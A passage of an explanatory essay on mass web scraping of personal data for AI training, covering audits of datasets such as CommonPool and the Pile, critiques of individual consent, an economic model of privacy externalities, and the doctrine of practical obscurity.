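# Mass scraping of personal data for AI training and its collective privacy harms

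## What is scraped, and how much of it is about people?

Web scraping is the automated extraction and storage of content from websites. Price-comparison services, journalists and academics have long used it. More recently, it has become one of the main ways companies and researchers collect training data for generative AI systems, which learn patterns from enormous numbers of examples in order to produce text, images or sound. The data comes from news sites, forums, social media, public registers and personal blogs. Because people wrote this material and appear in it, the resulting datasets contain information about identifiable individuals, who often do not know the datasets exist.

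Some of the privacy problems caused by scraping concern one person's own data, while others are collective. A résumé names referees and sometimes children, a photograph catches bystanders, and facts that reveal little on separate pages can reveal a good deal when combined. How much this matters depends first on what the collections contain. Developers often do not let outsiders inspect their data, so the best evidence comes from published datasets. In one of the largest, DataComp CommonPool, outsiders can trace a picture from a web page to the point where a model could be trained on it.

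### From a web page to a model

CommonPool is a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that a team of machine-learning researchers released in April 2023 for training models that connect pictures with words. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) describe how the team built it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. The team started with snapshots from 2014 to 2022 made by Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages with a crawler (a program that follows links from page to page) and gives the archives away. They extracted image links and alt text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it, and used the alt text as captions. After removing duplicates, they managed to download 16.8 billion images. They then discarded what automatic filters marked as toxic or sexually explicit, ran a face detector over the images, and dropped pictures that also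 appear in the tests used to score such models.

CommonPool is a table in which each row holds a link to an image, rather than the image itself, along with a caption and some technical details. It comes with a script that downloads every image from its original address, so anyone who uses CommonPool scrapes the web again and gets whatever is still online that day. When Hong and colleagues ran the script on a sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. Dead links were the most common cause, at 35.4% of the failures, and in another 19.0% the server refused access. One website that had supplied about 0.4% of the dataset, or some 50 million items, now shows visitors a login screen. The captions of the missing images are still in the table, and anyone who downloaded the images earlier presumably still has them.

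Hugging Face, which distributes the table of links, had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets by the time of the audit. That count includes smaller subsets, and people who download the table don't necessarily fetch every picture it links to. The count therefore doesn't support Hong and colleagues' inference that users have crawled the 12.8 billion links more than two million times.

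Common Crawl reports that its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Its June crawl reached 40.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), and no earlier crawl had visited 479 million of its 2.10 billion addresses (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) treats the archives as the output of a sampling process, so Hong and colleagues overstate the organisation's reach when they describe it as crawling the entire web. Whether a given page about a given person enters a training set depends partly on when the crawler visits.

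The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, released for consultation in July 2026. Targeted scraping follows collection criteria such as a language, a topic or a web domain, while in untargeted scraping the software may follow every link it discovers. The board worries that in untargeted scraping a short list of starting addresses keeps growing, and the organisation in charge ends up knowing little about whose data it holds. *The two sides of web scraping*, a post from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, instead reserves "scraping" for selective extraction from particular sites and calls the mass collection of pages "spidering".

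CommonPool falls between targeted and untargeted scraping. Its curators selected images that had alt text and passed the filters, but none of these criteria concerned people, and the search for faces began only after the images were downloaded. The EDPB's sequence puts the decision about what to exclude before extraction, cleaning and storage.

### Whose data, and whose decision

European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether the identification is direct or indirect. This includes names and faces, as well as descriptions without a name if other available information would link them to one individual. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).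 The organisation that runs the scraper is not necessarily the controller. If an AI developer hires a firm to scrape to its instructions, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) will generally regard the developer as the controller. If the developer obtains a dataset that another organisation scraped for its own purposes, each is normally responsible for its own processing.

A photograph of a wedding guest can involve five parties. The guest is the data subject, the photographer owns the copyright, the photographer's company uploads the picture as an advertisement, a hosting site decides who may view and copy it, and a curator adds it to a dataset years later. Hong and colleagues separate these roles because the people in them can want different things. The company wants publicity, while the guest may never have heard of the upload. The site may object to crawlers through robots.txt, a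 file of requests that a crawler can ignore, but its reasons may be server costs or copyright, which have nothing to do with the guest. CommonPool's curators wrote that they intended the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed models, but they released the table under a licence that permits commercial use.

The same confusion surrounded LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION had released a year before CommonPool, its intended successor. It too was a table of links drawn from Common Crawl, with about five billion entries, and CommonPool's curators acknowledge that the two overlap substantially. When someone found photographs from their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION hosted none of the images. The reply was accurate about where the files were,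 but it left the patient to deal with a website that had nothing to do with the dataset.

LAION withdrew the whole LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024, LAION released a version without the links to the detected material. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed that they had trained on parts of LAION-5B. Its creators had advised against using it in deployed applications without careful investigation.

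### What the CommonPool audit found

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million items, 0.1% of CommonPool, with the script's default settings. They ran software to extract text from the images, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, addresses, card numbers and similar data. Presidio flagged names in 3.3 million image texts and 1.3 million captions, and government identity numbers in several thousand items. Many of these flags were wrong. For example, Presidio wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers. The researchers therefore used it only to find candidates, which they checked themselves, and counted only what they could confirm. These confirmed counts are small but fairly reliable, and should be cited as findings instead of the raw counts.

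Hong and colleagues confirmed that CommonPool included credit cards with full names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US Social Security numbers, and birth certificates (mainly of celebrities). Some owners had probably put the documents online themselves. The researchers traced one Social Security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the same name, but CommonPool linked to a copy on a different hosting site, so taking down the original would not have removed the copy. The journalist Eileen Guo went beyond this evidence when she wrote, in *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples*, that the set probably contained millions of images of passports, credit cards and similar documents. The audit gives no total for identity documents, and its figures in the millions are for faces.

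A search for sensitive traits found 142 items in which a person's full name appeared with their religion (42 items), race or ethnicity (81) or sexual orientation (22). A few items fit more than one category. Over a third of the items on sexual orientation came from news sites. In one, a secondary-school student had given an interview about attending a queer event and supplied the photograph. Some of the religion and race items are about public figures for whom this information is common knowledge. Across the whole sample, about 113,000 items mention a celebrity by name.

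On children, a keyword search found birth certificates, a passport, and a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. Measuring how common such items are was less successful. Sites that the web-services company Cloudflare classes as safe for children accounted for 12,698 items, mostly toys and cartoons. A narrower list, of sites in programmes that certify compliance with the US children's privacy law, produced 315 items, of which 14 showed a child's face and 14 contained a name. Hong and colleagues estimate that the full dataset holds between 272,000 and 358,000 items from the certified sites, but this counts every item from those sites, and the great majority of the 315 contained no personal information about a child.

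The résumés are the best-measured part of the audit. A keyword search of the text in images found 3,634 that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously a template or a fake. The researchers then searched for each applicant online and matched 168 of them to a public profile or press coverage that shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

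Since the sample is random, each confirmed item represents about a thousand in the full set, so the central estimate is 168,000. The number of confirmed items could vary by chance, with a standard error of roughly its square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues allow about two and a half standard errors either way, a wider margin than usual because they make several estimates at once. This gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and their headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the lower end.

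False positives hardly affect this figure, because a person checked every document. The figure is more likely to be too low. In the researchers' own test on 100 pictures, the text-reading software recovered only 68% of the legible words, so the keyword search must have missed résumés. The count also excluded applicants without a public profile. If all 805 documents belonged to real people, the total would be nearer 800,000. However, 20 of the 168 had duplicates on several hosting sites, so there are fewer people than pictures. Hong and colleagues overlook this difference when they later write of 136,000 individuals' résumés.

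Most of the 168 gave contact details. Some gave a date of birth, marital status, disability, religion, a criminal record or a passport number. Several also disclosed other people's details, including referees' telephone numbers, a father's name and children's dates of birth. The most common sources were image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, where the uploader may not have been the applicant. Of the 70 links recorded in the Internet Archive, most dated from before 2022, so the uploaders could not have had today's image generators in mind.

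Some of the information is invisible to the person who uploads it. Cameras write details called Exif tags into picture files, and CommonPool's script extracts and stores them. About 102,000 pictures in the sample, which is a thousandth of the dataset, had a location tag. Hong and colleagues re-read the tags of 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests about 29,000 such pictures in the sample. Around 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had a full name in the tags.

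### Why blurring missed so many faces

CommonPool's curators wrote in their documentation that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data, and their main remedy was to blur faces. They used a detector called SCRFD to locate faces, and the download script blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. The face locations are distributed with the table, so anyone who wants to collect faces can also use them to find faces in the images.

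The curators had tested SCRFD and found that 76% of its detections were really faces (its precision) and that it detected 91% of the real faces (its recall). Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did better on both, at 86% and 94%. Across billions of pictures, a detector with 91% recall would still miss a great many faces.

Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random items to check for faces that SCRFD had missed, and it flagged 1,445. They inspected these by hand and found that 357 were drawings or cartoons, 234 contained no face, and 854, or 0.85% of the sample, showed real human faces. Scaled up to 12.8 billion items, that rate gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million pictures with real faces that SCRFD missed.

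This is a lower bound because it excludes faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but overlooked others. Rekognition found additional faces in roughly 1,500 such pictures. However, the faces in most of the 854 items were small, under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), and a stranger would struggle to recognise anybody from the face alone. "100 million unblurred faces" is therefore a fair summary of the tool's failure but a poor estimate of how many people it exposed. Context can sometimes help identify a person when the face does not, and 155 of the 854 items mentioned a location and 52 a name. Of the same 854 items, 48 showed a child under 13. Among the 139 pictures that showed a face and stated a named person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no mark for the blurring script to use.

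The missed faces were also darker on average than the detected ones, and younger by Rekognition's estimate. Hong and colleagues cautiously link this to known failures of face detection on darker skin, but Rekognition has its own biases, so the comparison cannot show whether they are right. Even successful blurring leaves some personal information in the pictures, since the curators found that models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify race and gender much better than chance.

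### Personal information in text collections

Language models learn from text, which comes in larger quantities and is harder to check by hand. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, an open collection from 2020 with 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They looked for strings formatted like email addresses, internet (IP) addresses and North American telephone numbers, checked 250 detections of each type by hand, and reduced the totals by the error rate they found.

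| Type of string | Detected | Estimated genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 prefix | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

The correction matters most for telephone numbers, where nearly four in five detections were something else, such as a part number or a constant from a computer program. Even after correction, there is about one email address per 30,000 tokens. These are counts of occurrences, so a frequently quoted address may be counted many times, and an address can belong to an office rather than a person. Subramani and colleagues measured how many detections were correct, but not how many genuine items their patterns missed. The search also did not cover names, which make up nearly all the personal information that broader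 tools detect.

*Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) examines 2.61 million Japanese web texts from Common Crawl. A name-recognition model found a personal name in 1.06 million of them, or 41%. The researchers then searched those texts for information that Japanese law singles out for special care, such as medical history, disability and criminal proceedings. Two small language models agreed on 2,373 candidates, and a larger model re-examined these and kept 1,216. The largest groups were medical history (377 texts) and disability (316). The total includes 65 texts on sexual orientation or gender identity, which the Japanese statute does not list.

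The figure of one text in about 2,100 is almost certainly too low. One of the small models alone flagged 72,262 texts, and a manual check of 100 found 11% of its flags correct. That implies about 8,000 genuine cases, several times the final count. Most of them were lost because Minamoto and colleagues required the two models to agree. They wanted clean examples for training a classifier, not a census. A check of only 100 texts leaves wide uncertainty, but the true share could easily be one text in a few hundred, and the whole corpus has 184 million texts.

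Other collections give different rates, partly because they hold different material. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports telephone numbers in 5.6% and email addresses in 5.5% of the 93,695 records in a dataset built around web-scraping tasks. Some of this is ordinary business information, such as the 48 records that refer to a single studio, which had put its booking number and its trainers' names on its own pages. Scanned documents can contain more sensitive data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) identified sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents, 4.0% of a widely used collection of scans, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Many of these numbers came from old personnel files, from a time when American employers routinely used them to identify staff.

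These percentages cannot be averaged into one figure for how much scraped material is about people, because the units differ (pictures, web texts, database records, scanned documents) and so do the definitions, which range from any personal name to a diagnosis. Names appear throughout the material, and contact details are common. Legally sensitive facts about a named person are a small share of the material but still numerous in total.

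### What developers disclose, and what is not scraping

All these measurements come from publicly available datasets. Subramani and colleagues chose the Pile and the Pythia models trained on it because most modern language models do not have open training data. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, does list its sources, which include FineWeb-2, a set of five billion documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The report adds that FineWeb-2's processing anonymises email and public IP addresses but may leave names and telephone numbers.

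Less is known about what large commercial developers train on than about LAION-5B, a dataset that anybody could examine. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, because companies often do not reveal their training data. EDRi cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal interview in which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she did not know where the training videos for Sora, the company's video generator, had come from. Italy's data protection authority asked OpenAI in March 2024 whether Sora's training involved personal data. Without a list of sources, outsiders can only draw inferences from audits of other datasets. A developer that trains on Common Crawl has taken in the kind of material those audits describe, except for whatever its own filters removed.

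Training sets also contain personal data from sources other than scraped pages. A developer may license text or pictures from a publisher or an archive, or use works under an open licence. In both cases the copyright holder gives permission, and is often not the person the material is about. Common Corpus, for example, is a collection of two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text, and its makers still ran a detector over it to find and replace personal information.

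A social network that trains a model on its own users' posts doesn't need a crawler because it already has the posts, and the users have an account and terms of service with the company. The EDPB therefore treats an organisation's own data as outside the scope of its scraping guidelines, but notes that data protection law still applies. Chatbot logs are different because they record what people type to an assistant in what feels like a private exchange, sometimes about their health or relatives. Those words may never have appeared on a public page.

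## Why does individual consent not settle the matter?

Privacy law in many countries relies heavily on consent. If an organisation tells people what it will do with their data and they agree, the law usually allows it, and if they refuse, the refusal should protect them. Critics argue that people who appear in scraped data never get a real choice. They also argue that even a perfectly informed choice would not be enough, because data from people who agree reveals things about people who refused. Better notices and tools might reduce the first problem but not the second.

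### No one to ask, and too much to explain

The law usually gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits, an arrangement the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls "privacy self-management". In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argues that this does not give people meaningful control. His reasons are mostly structural, so they apply even to careful people. Too many organisations hold personal data for anyone to deal with each one separately. Many harms also arise only when someone combines data that different organisations collected over the years, and nobody can weigh up a disclosure without knowing what later recipients will do with it.

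Even expertise does little to help people judge the privacy risks they consent to. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove admits that after more than 25 years of studying privacy he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell or post about his life on Facebook. To judge the risk properly, he would have to question a company's engineers, read its data transfer agreements and review the data behind its algorithms. Shorter notices don't solve this. Solove cites experiments by Omri Ben-Shahar in which simpler notices had essentially no effect on what people understood. He also cites a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

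Those people had at least dealt with the company. A wedding guest whose picture ends up in CommonPool has no account with the dataset's curators or the developers who use it, so there is no point at which either would ask for consent. *The Great Scrape*, by Solove and the law scholar Woodrow Hartzog, adds that data subjects are largely missing from the lawsuits over scraping. Most of these suits are between the scraper and the company whose site it scraped, and they concern property or contract. Hugging Face links CommonPool to a tool that lets people search for their data and have it removed, but Hong and colleagues object that people must first know they are in the dataset.

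Some parts of the consent process may still be worth keeping. The philosopher Daniel Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that if the complaint is that people lack agency over their data, it makes little sense to take away even a flawed source of agency. For instance, a published list of training sources would let journalists and regulators check a developer's claims even if hardly any of the people whose data was used read it.

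These objections all concern how organisations obtain consent. A developer could respond to them by training only on material from people who had understood everything and agreed.

### How one person's consent exposes another

Even that developer's data would expose people who had not agreed. Some of it would mention them directly, as a résumé mentions referees. Many people can be exposed this way. About 270,000 people installed the app that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook data. The app also gave access to their friends' profiles, so the firm obtained data on some 87 million users, according to figures cited in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021). That is more than 300 profiles for each person who installed it. A stricter rule could in principle deal with such cases by requiring agreement from everyone the data mentions.

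Inference is harder to deal with, because the data need not mention the exposed person at all. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call the problem "the tyranny of the minority". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A minority of people disclose a sensitive fact about themselves, along with ordinary facts that are easy to observe.
2. The ordinary facts correlate with the sensitive one, and the minority is similar enough to everyone else for the correlation to hold generally.
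3. The ordinary facts about everyone else are available.
4. A company can therefore estimate the sensitive fact about people who never disclosed it, and act on the estimate.

Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of the US retailer Target. Some customers had told the company they were pregnant by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for what was distinctive about these women's shopping, then searched for the same pattern in the records of customers who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that a refusal becomes less valuable as the people who agree become more representative. Past a certain point, a company loses almost nothing when one more person refuses.

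How far this goes depends on the second and third steps. People who disclose a fact may differ from those who hide it, which would make predictions about the second group less reliable. For example, Facebook users who state their sexual orientation may behave differently on the site from those who conceal it. Target also needed the other customers' purchase records, so it had nothing to match for someone who paid cash and carried no loyalty card. Control over ordinary facts therefore offers some protection, but not much against a scraper, because those facts are often already on public pages.

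The minority can be small. Mühlhoff (2023) points out in *Predictive privacy* that Facebook has more than two billion users, so even a small percentage who state their orientation would supply several million examples for training a model.

### Who is wronged, and how

People who accept this argument disagree about what exactly is wrong, and so about what to do.

Barocas and Nissenbaum object that consent and anonymisation have become the only tests, so an organisation that passes them can do almost anything with the data without having to justify its purpose. They contrast this with medical research, where a review board judges whether a study's risks are acceptable before any patient sees a consent form. Patients still decide whether to take part, but they choose only among studies the board has approved.

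Viljoen's more radical argument separates the "vertical" relation between a person and the organisation that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share a trait. In her main example, a former gang member, Adam, posts pictures of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A firm buys the site and trains a recognition system on the pictures, and the police use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared the pictures willingly and approves of the result, so giving him stronger rights would not help Ben. In a shorter essay, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen writes that even if she gave "gold standard consent" and received a wage, her data would help a company profile and act upon other women and other cat lovers.

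Economists would call what happens to Ben an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it misses two things. First, a data company wants the links between people because they provide much of the data's value, whereas a polluter would gladly do without the pollution. Second, the description leaves out who is harmed. Suppose Alice installs a video doorbell and shares its alerts with her neighbours and the police. Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, had no say in this. Both may gain some security, but Cara runs the greater risk of violence from the police or other neighbours. For Viljoen, the wrong is that the data reinforces an existing inequality. She therefore rejects proposals to give people property rights in their data or pay them for it, since Adam would still sell his. She argues instead for democratic institutions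 that decide which uses of data to allow.

Her account does not quite fit scraping, because most data subjects have no vertical relation with an AI developer. Her criticism of individual bargains applies better to proposed remedies, such as licensing schemes and data dividends, than to current scraping.

Mühlhoff is more concerned with the person whom a prediction is about. He defines a violation of "predictive privacy" as predicting personal information about an individual or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct, so a shop that marks a customer as pregnant violates her predictive privacy even if she isn't. A statistical finding describes a population, and applying it to one member is a guess, a step he calls crossing the "prediction gap". Predictive privacy is a stricter standard than the "right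 to reasonable inferences" that Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed, since even a well-founded prediction can violate it. Anonymising the training data doesn't help, because the patterns remain after names are removed. Mühlhoff therefore wants limits on the processing of large anonymised datasets, which the GDPR leaves mostly unregulated.

Researchers on group privacy ask whether groups themselves have interests that privacy should protect, including groups that exist only because an algorithm sorted people into them. Much of this work is gathered in Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), *Group Privacy*. A report that one neighbourhood has a high rate of some disease might harm all its residents without identifying any of them. Mühlhoff keeps his own concept separate from group privacy because a prediction can lead to one person being mistreated without a whole group being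 mistreated.

### A market with two people

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the externality in a market. In the smallest version of the model, a platform wants to estimate one trait for each of two people. The traits, X₁ and X₂, are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.9. Each person can share a signal equal to their trait plus independent noise of variance 1. Without any data, the platform's best guess for each trait is 0, and its expected squared error is 1. The "leaked information" about a person is how much data reduces that error.

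Suppose only the first person shares their signal, which has variance 2 (the trait plus the noise) and covariance 0.9 with the second person's trait. The error in estimating the second person's trait then falls by 0.9²/2 = 0.405, to 0.595. If the second person also shares, the error falls by a further 0.595²/(0.595 + 1) = 0.222.

| Who shares | Leaked information about the second person |
|---|---|
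| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the first person | 0.405 |
| Only the second person | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.627 |

With no correlation, the second person's signal would always add 0.5. Here it adds only 0.222 once the first person has shared.

Suppose each person values their privacy at v per unit of leaked information, and the platform values a unit at 1. If the first person sells, the second loses 0.405v whether or not they sell too. By selling, the second person loses only another 0.222v, so a platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers need pay no more than that. The same reasoning applies to the first person. Each therefore receives 0.222v for a loss of 0.627v, and the platform compensates neither for the 0.405v they lose through the other's sale. At this correlation, the platform even pays less for both signals (0.444v) than it would for one alone (0.5v).

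When v = 2, the information is worth twice as much to the people as to the platform, so ideally they would share none of it. The platform pays each person 0.444, receives information worth 1.254 and makes a profit of 0.366. Each person is worse off by 0.810, so the two people and the platform together lose 1.254. The market produces a net loss whenever v is between 1 and about 2.82. Below 1, sharing is worthwhile overall, and above 2.82, the platform can't afford to buy the information.

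Acemoglu and colleagues assume, in the platform's favor, that it can bring about the outcome in which both people sell. If neither expected the other to sell, both would turn down 0.444, because a person who sells alone loses 1. Without the assumption, the platform could get both to sell by paying one person the full 0.5v and the other 0.222v, which stays profitable up to a v of about 1.74. The excessive sharing therefore does not depend entirely on the assumption.

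Someone who refuses to sell their data can fare worse still, although the refusal works exactly as the law intends. Suppose the first person values privacy at 0.5 and the second at 10. The first sells her signal for 0.25. The second withholds hers because she would ask for more than the platform is willing to pay, but she still loses 4.05, while the platform gains 0.655.

A correlation of 0.9 is more typical of close relatives than of strangers, but many weak correlations can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two communities of ten people each, with correlations of 0.05 inside each community. Members of one community value their privacy at 0.9. If members of the other value theirs at 3, the paper's condition implies that a correlation of 0.12 between the communities is enough to make the whole market harmful. The market becomes harmful easily in this example because,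 at a privacy value of 0.9, the first community's sales create hardly any benefit.

None of these values comes from measurements of real people. The model is relevant to the proposal that developers should pay for data, rather than to current scraping, which happens without payment or permission. It shows how people could all be free to refuse and still end up with too little privacy. It also weakens the common inference that people who give up their data cheaply do not care about privacy, since a low price may only mean that others have already exposed them, though a low price is not evidence that they do care.

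Competition between platforms does not fix the problem in the model and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would fix it, but the authority would have to know everyone's preferences and correlations. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a trusted mediator who removes the correlation before passing data on. For two people whose traits have a correlation of 0.9, the mediator would pass on the first person's signal minus 0.9 times the second's, which is uncorrelated with the second person's trait. The mediator therefore needs data from people who do not want to share it. Acemoglu and colleagues also state that the platform still learns as much as before about those who share, but in this example any signal that reveals nothing about the second person can reduce the error about the first by at most 0.19, compared with 0.5 without the mediator.

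### Is an inference a violation of privacy?

The model counts any improvement in a guess about someone as a loss of privacy. Ten privacy researchers reject that definition in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Cynthia Dwork, co-invented differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a published result. The paper gives the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk. The paper argues that the studies did not violate his privacy, because saying they did would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

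Kenny and colleagues studied the US Census Bureau's new privacy protections and found that predictions of voters' ethnicity from surnames and addresses were about as accurate with the protected data as with the old data. They took this as a sign that the protection might fall short. Bun and colleagues replied that it was a sign of success, because the census is supposed to reveal patterns in the population while hiding individual answers. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the more general point that if privacy loss means everything an observer learns from a release, then any general knowledge gained from it counts as a violation.

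Differential privacy instead compares a result that includes a person's record with one that leaves it out. In the two-person example, the before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 0.627 for the second person, while the comparison with and without her own signal gives 0.222. The disagreement is about whether the remaining 0.405 counts as a privacy loss. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang investigate how much private information about one person can be learned from other people's records even under differential privacy.

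The objection is convincing for broad patterns, since it would be strange to say that the patients in the smoking studies exposed Mr S. It is much less convincing for close ties. Bun and colleagues argue that a prediction of ethnicity is not about the individual because it changes when she moves house. But if one identical twin publishes her genome, the resulting predictions about the other stay the same wherever she lives.

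Finding a pattern is also different from using it. Mr S might welcome a doctor's warning and resent an insurer's higher premium, although both rest on the same inference. Mühlhoff can agree that the studies were harmless, because his definition concerns the prediction about a particular person. But the definition is so broad that it would also cover a clinic that quietly offered earlier screening to people it predicted were smokers, so he would still need to explain which unequal treatment is bad. Viljoen's concern with inequality could supply that explanation. If the wrong lies in how a pattern is used, it supports rules about what people do with a model more directly than it supports a ban on collecting the data.

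### Benefits to others, and people who want to contribute

Sharing data can also help people who did not share. A genetic test may alert relatives to a disease early, and scraping makes web search, archives and some journalism possible. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that economists have often argued that markets produce too little data because sharing benefits others. Their model allows for such benefits. If both people in the example value privacy at 0.5, their sharing creates a total gain of 0.627, and if one of them refused, everyone would lose part of that gain.

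The benefits of data to others don't justify relying on individual consent, because a person's refusal to share data also affects others. But those benefits are a reason to doubt that less data is always better. Viljoen similarly warns that strong individual rights may block socially useful data production. An overall benefit can also hide who bears the harm. For example, a doorbell camera may make most people on a street feel safer while one resident does not.

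The hardest objection concerns people like Adam, who want to contribute. Solove's "consent dilemma" is that consent to data use often means little, while the obvious alternative, letting the law decide for people, denies them the choice. Mühlhoff accepts some of that loss of choice and argues that individuals should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose to data companies. The aim is to protect other people rather than the person who discloses, so this isn't strictly paternalism. But someone who writes publicly about an illness or about being gay may be doing it to help others in the same position, and a rule against such disclosures would still silence the people it was meant to protect.

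It makes more sense to restrict the organisations that use the data than the people who speak. Writers could then keep publishing while the law limited what a developer or an insurer did with their text. Many of the proposals cited here take this approach. Barocas and Nissenbaum want someone to judge the purpose before anyone asks for consent. Mühlhoff wants affected groups to be able to exercise data rights together, and collective lawsuits are appealing partly because they also let people act as a group. Such limits would still frustrate some willing contributors. Adam, for example, could post photos of his tattoos, but he could not insist that a company use them to help the police find Ben.

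Under collective control, a street could still vote for doorbell cameras over Cara's objection, and she would be no safer than if Alice had decided alone. Partly for this reason, Viljoen treats democracy as an egalitarian standard, so a majority vote alone would not justify the cameras if the risks fell mainly on Cara.

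## What harm is done by collecting what was already public?

Companies that scrape personal data often reply to critics that they copy only what anyone could already see. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, and OpenAI have both defended themselves this way. Many critics accept the factual claim and argue that the collection can still do harm, because it makes aggregation easy. Aggregation means joining separate pieces of information about a person so that the whole reveals more than the parts. The argument has four premises:

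1. Anyone who knew where to look could find each fact about a person.
2. Joined together, the facts reveal something that none of them revealed alone.
3. Finding and joining them took time and money, so hardly anyone did it, and this protected the person.
4. Scraping removes most of that cost.

If these points are true, scraping takes away a protection even when it exposes no secret. This is a loss of privacy only if people had some claim to the protection and weren't merely lucky to have it. Most of the disagreement is about whether they had such a claim.

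### Four harmless pages

Suppose four pages about an invented woman, Ruth Hallam, are online:

- Her résumé, on an old job site, gives her name, town and profession, and mentions that she rows.
- Her rowing club's newsletter thanks Ruth Hallam, the treasurer, for opening the boathouse at six every Tuesday and Friday.
- A photograph of her new greenhouse, posted under her name, has a location tag.
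- On a health forum, someone with a nickname asks how to keep rowing during treatment for Crohn's disease, and mentions being treasurer of a club in that town.

Ruth's name and her illness never appear on the same page, but together the pages give her home address, two mornings a week when she is out, and her diagnosis.

The result may also be wrong. It depends on three guesses: that the named pages all concern the same woman, that the greenhouse is at her home, and that she wrote the forum post. If each guess independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. An employer who acts on a wrong guess also harms someone.

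Suppose an investigator needs four hours to put this together. That would hardly stop anyone determined to find Ruth, but doing the same for 100,000 people would take 400,000 hours, or roughly 200 working years. The time required therefore protected people mainly from bulk searches and idle curiosity, which is where automation makes the most difference.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The phrase comes from the government's argument in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case. A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI had compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people from police and court information across the country. The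 journalists wanted only what was already on public record somewhere, so they argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect.

The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between a computerised summary and what someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". If the summary had been freely available, the justices reasoned, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it. They pointed out that 47 states restricted access to such summaries, even though the individual arrests and convictions were public. They also considered the passage of time, since people forget old offences but the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80.

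The ruling supports the claim that compiling public facts changes the privacy interest in them. It is much weaker authority against private scraping, because the Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. Medico gained no right to stop a reporter from visiting the courthouses. The result also depended on the Court's view that the Act is meant to expose what the government does, since Medico's record would have revealed little about that.

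Practical obscurity also hinders public scrutiny. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) calls the decision a "strikingly broad victory for the Government". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, says that the lawsuit began ten years before the decision and that the FBI released the files of two of the Medico brothers after they died.

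### What makes joining facts wrong?

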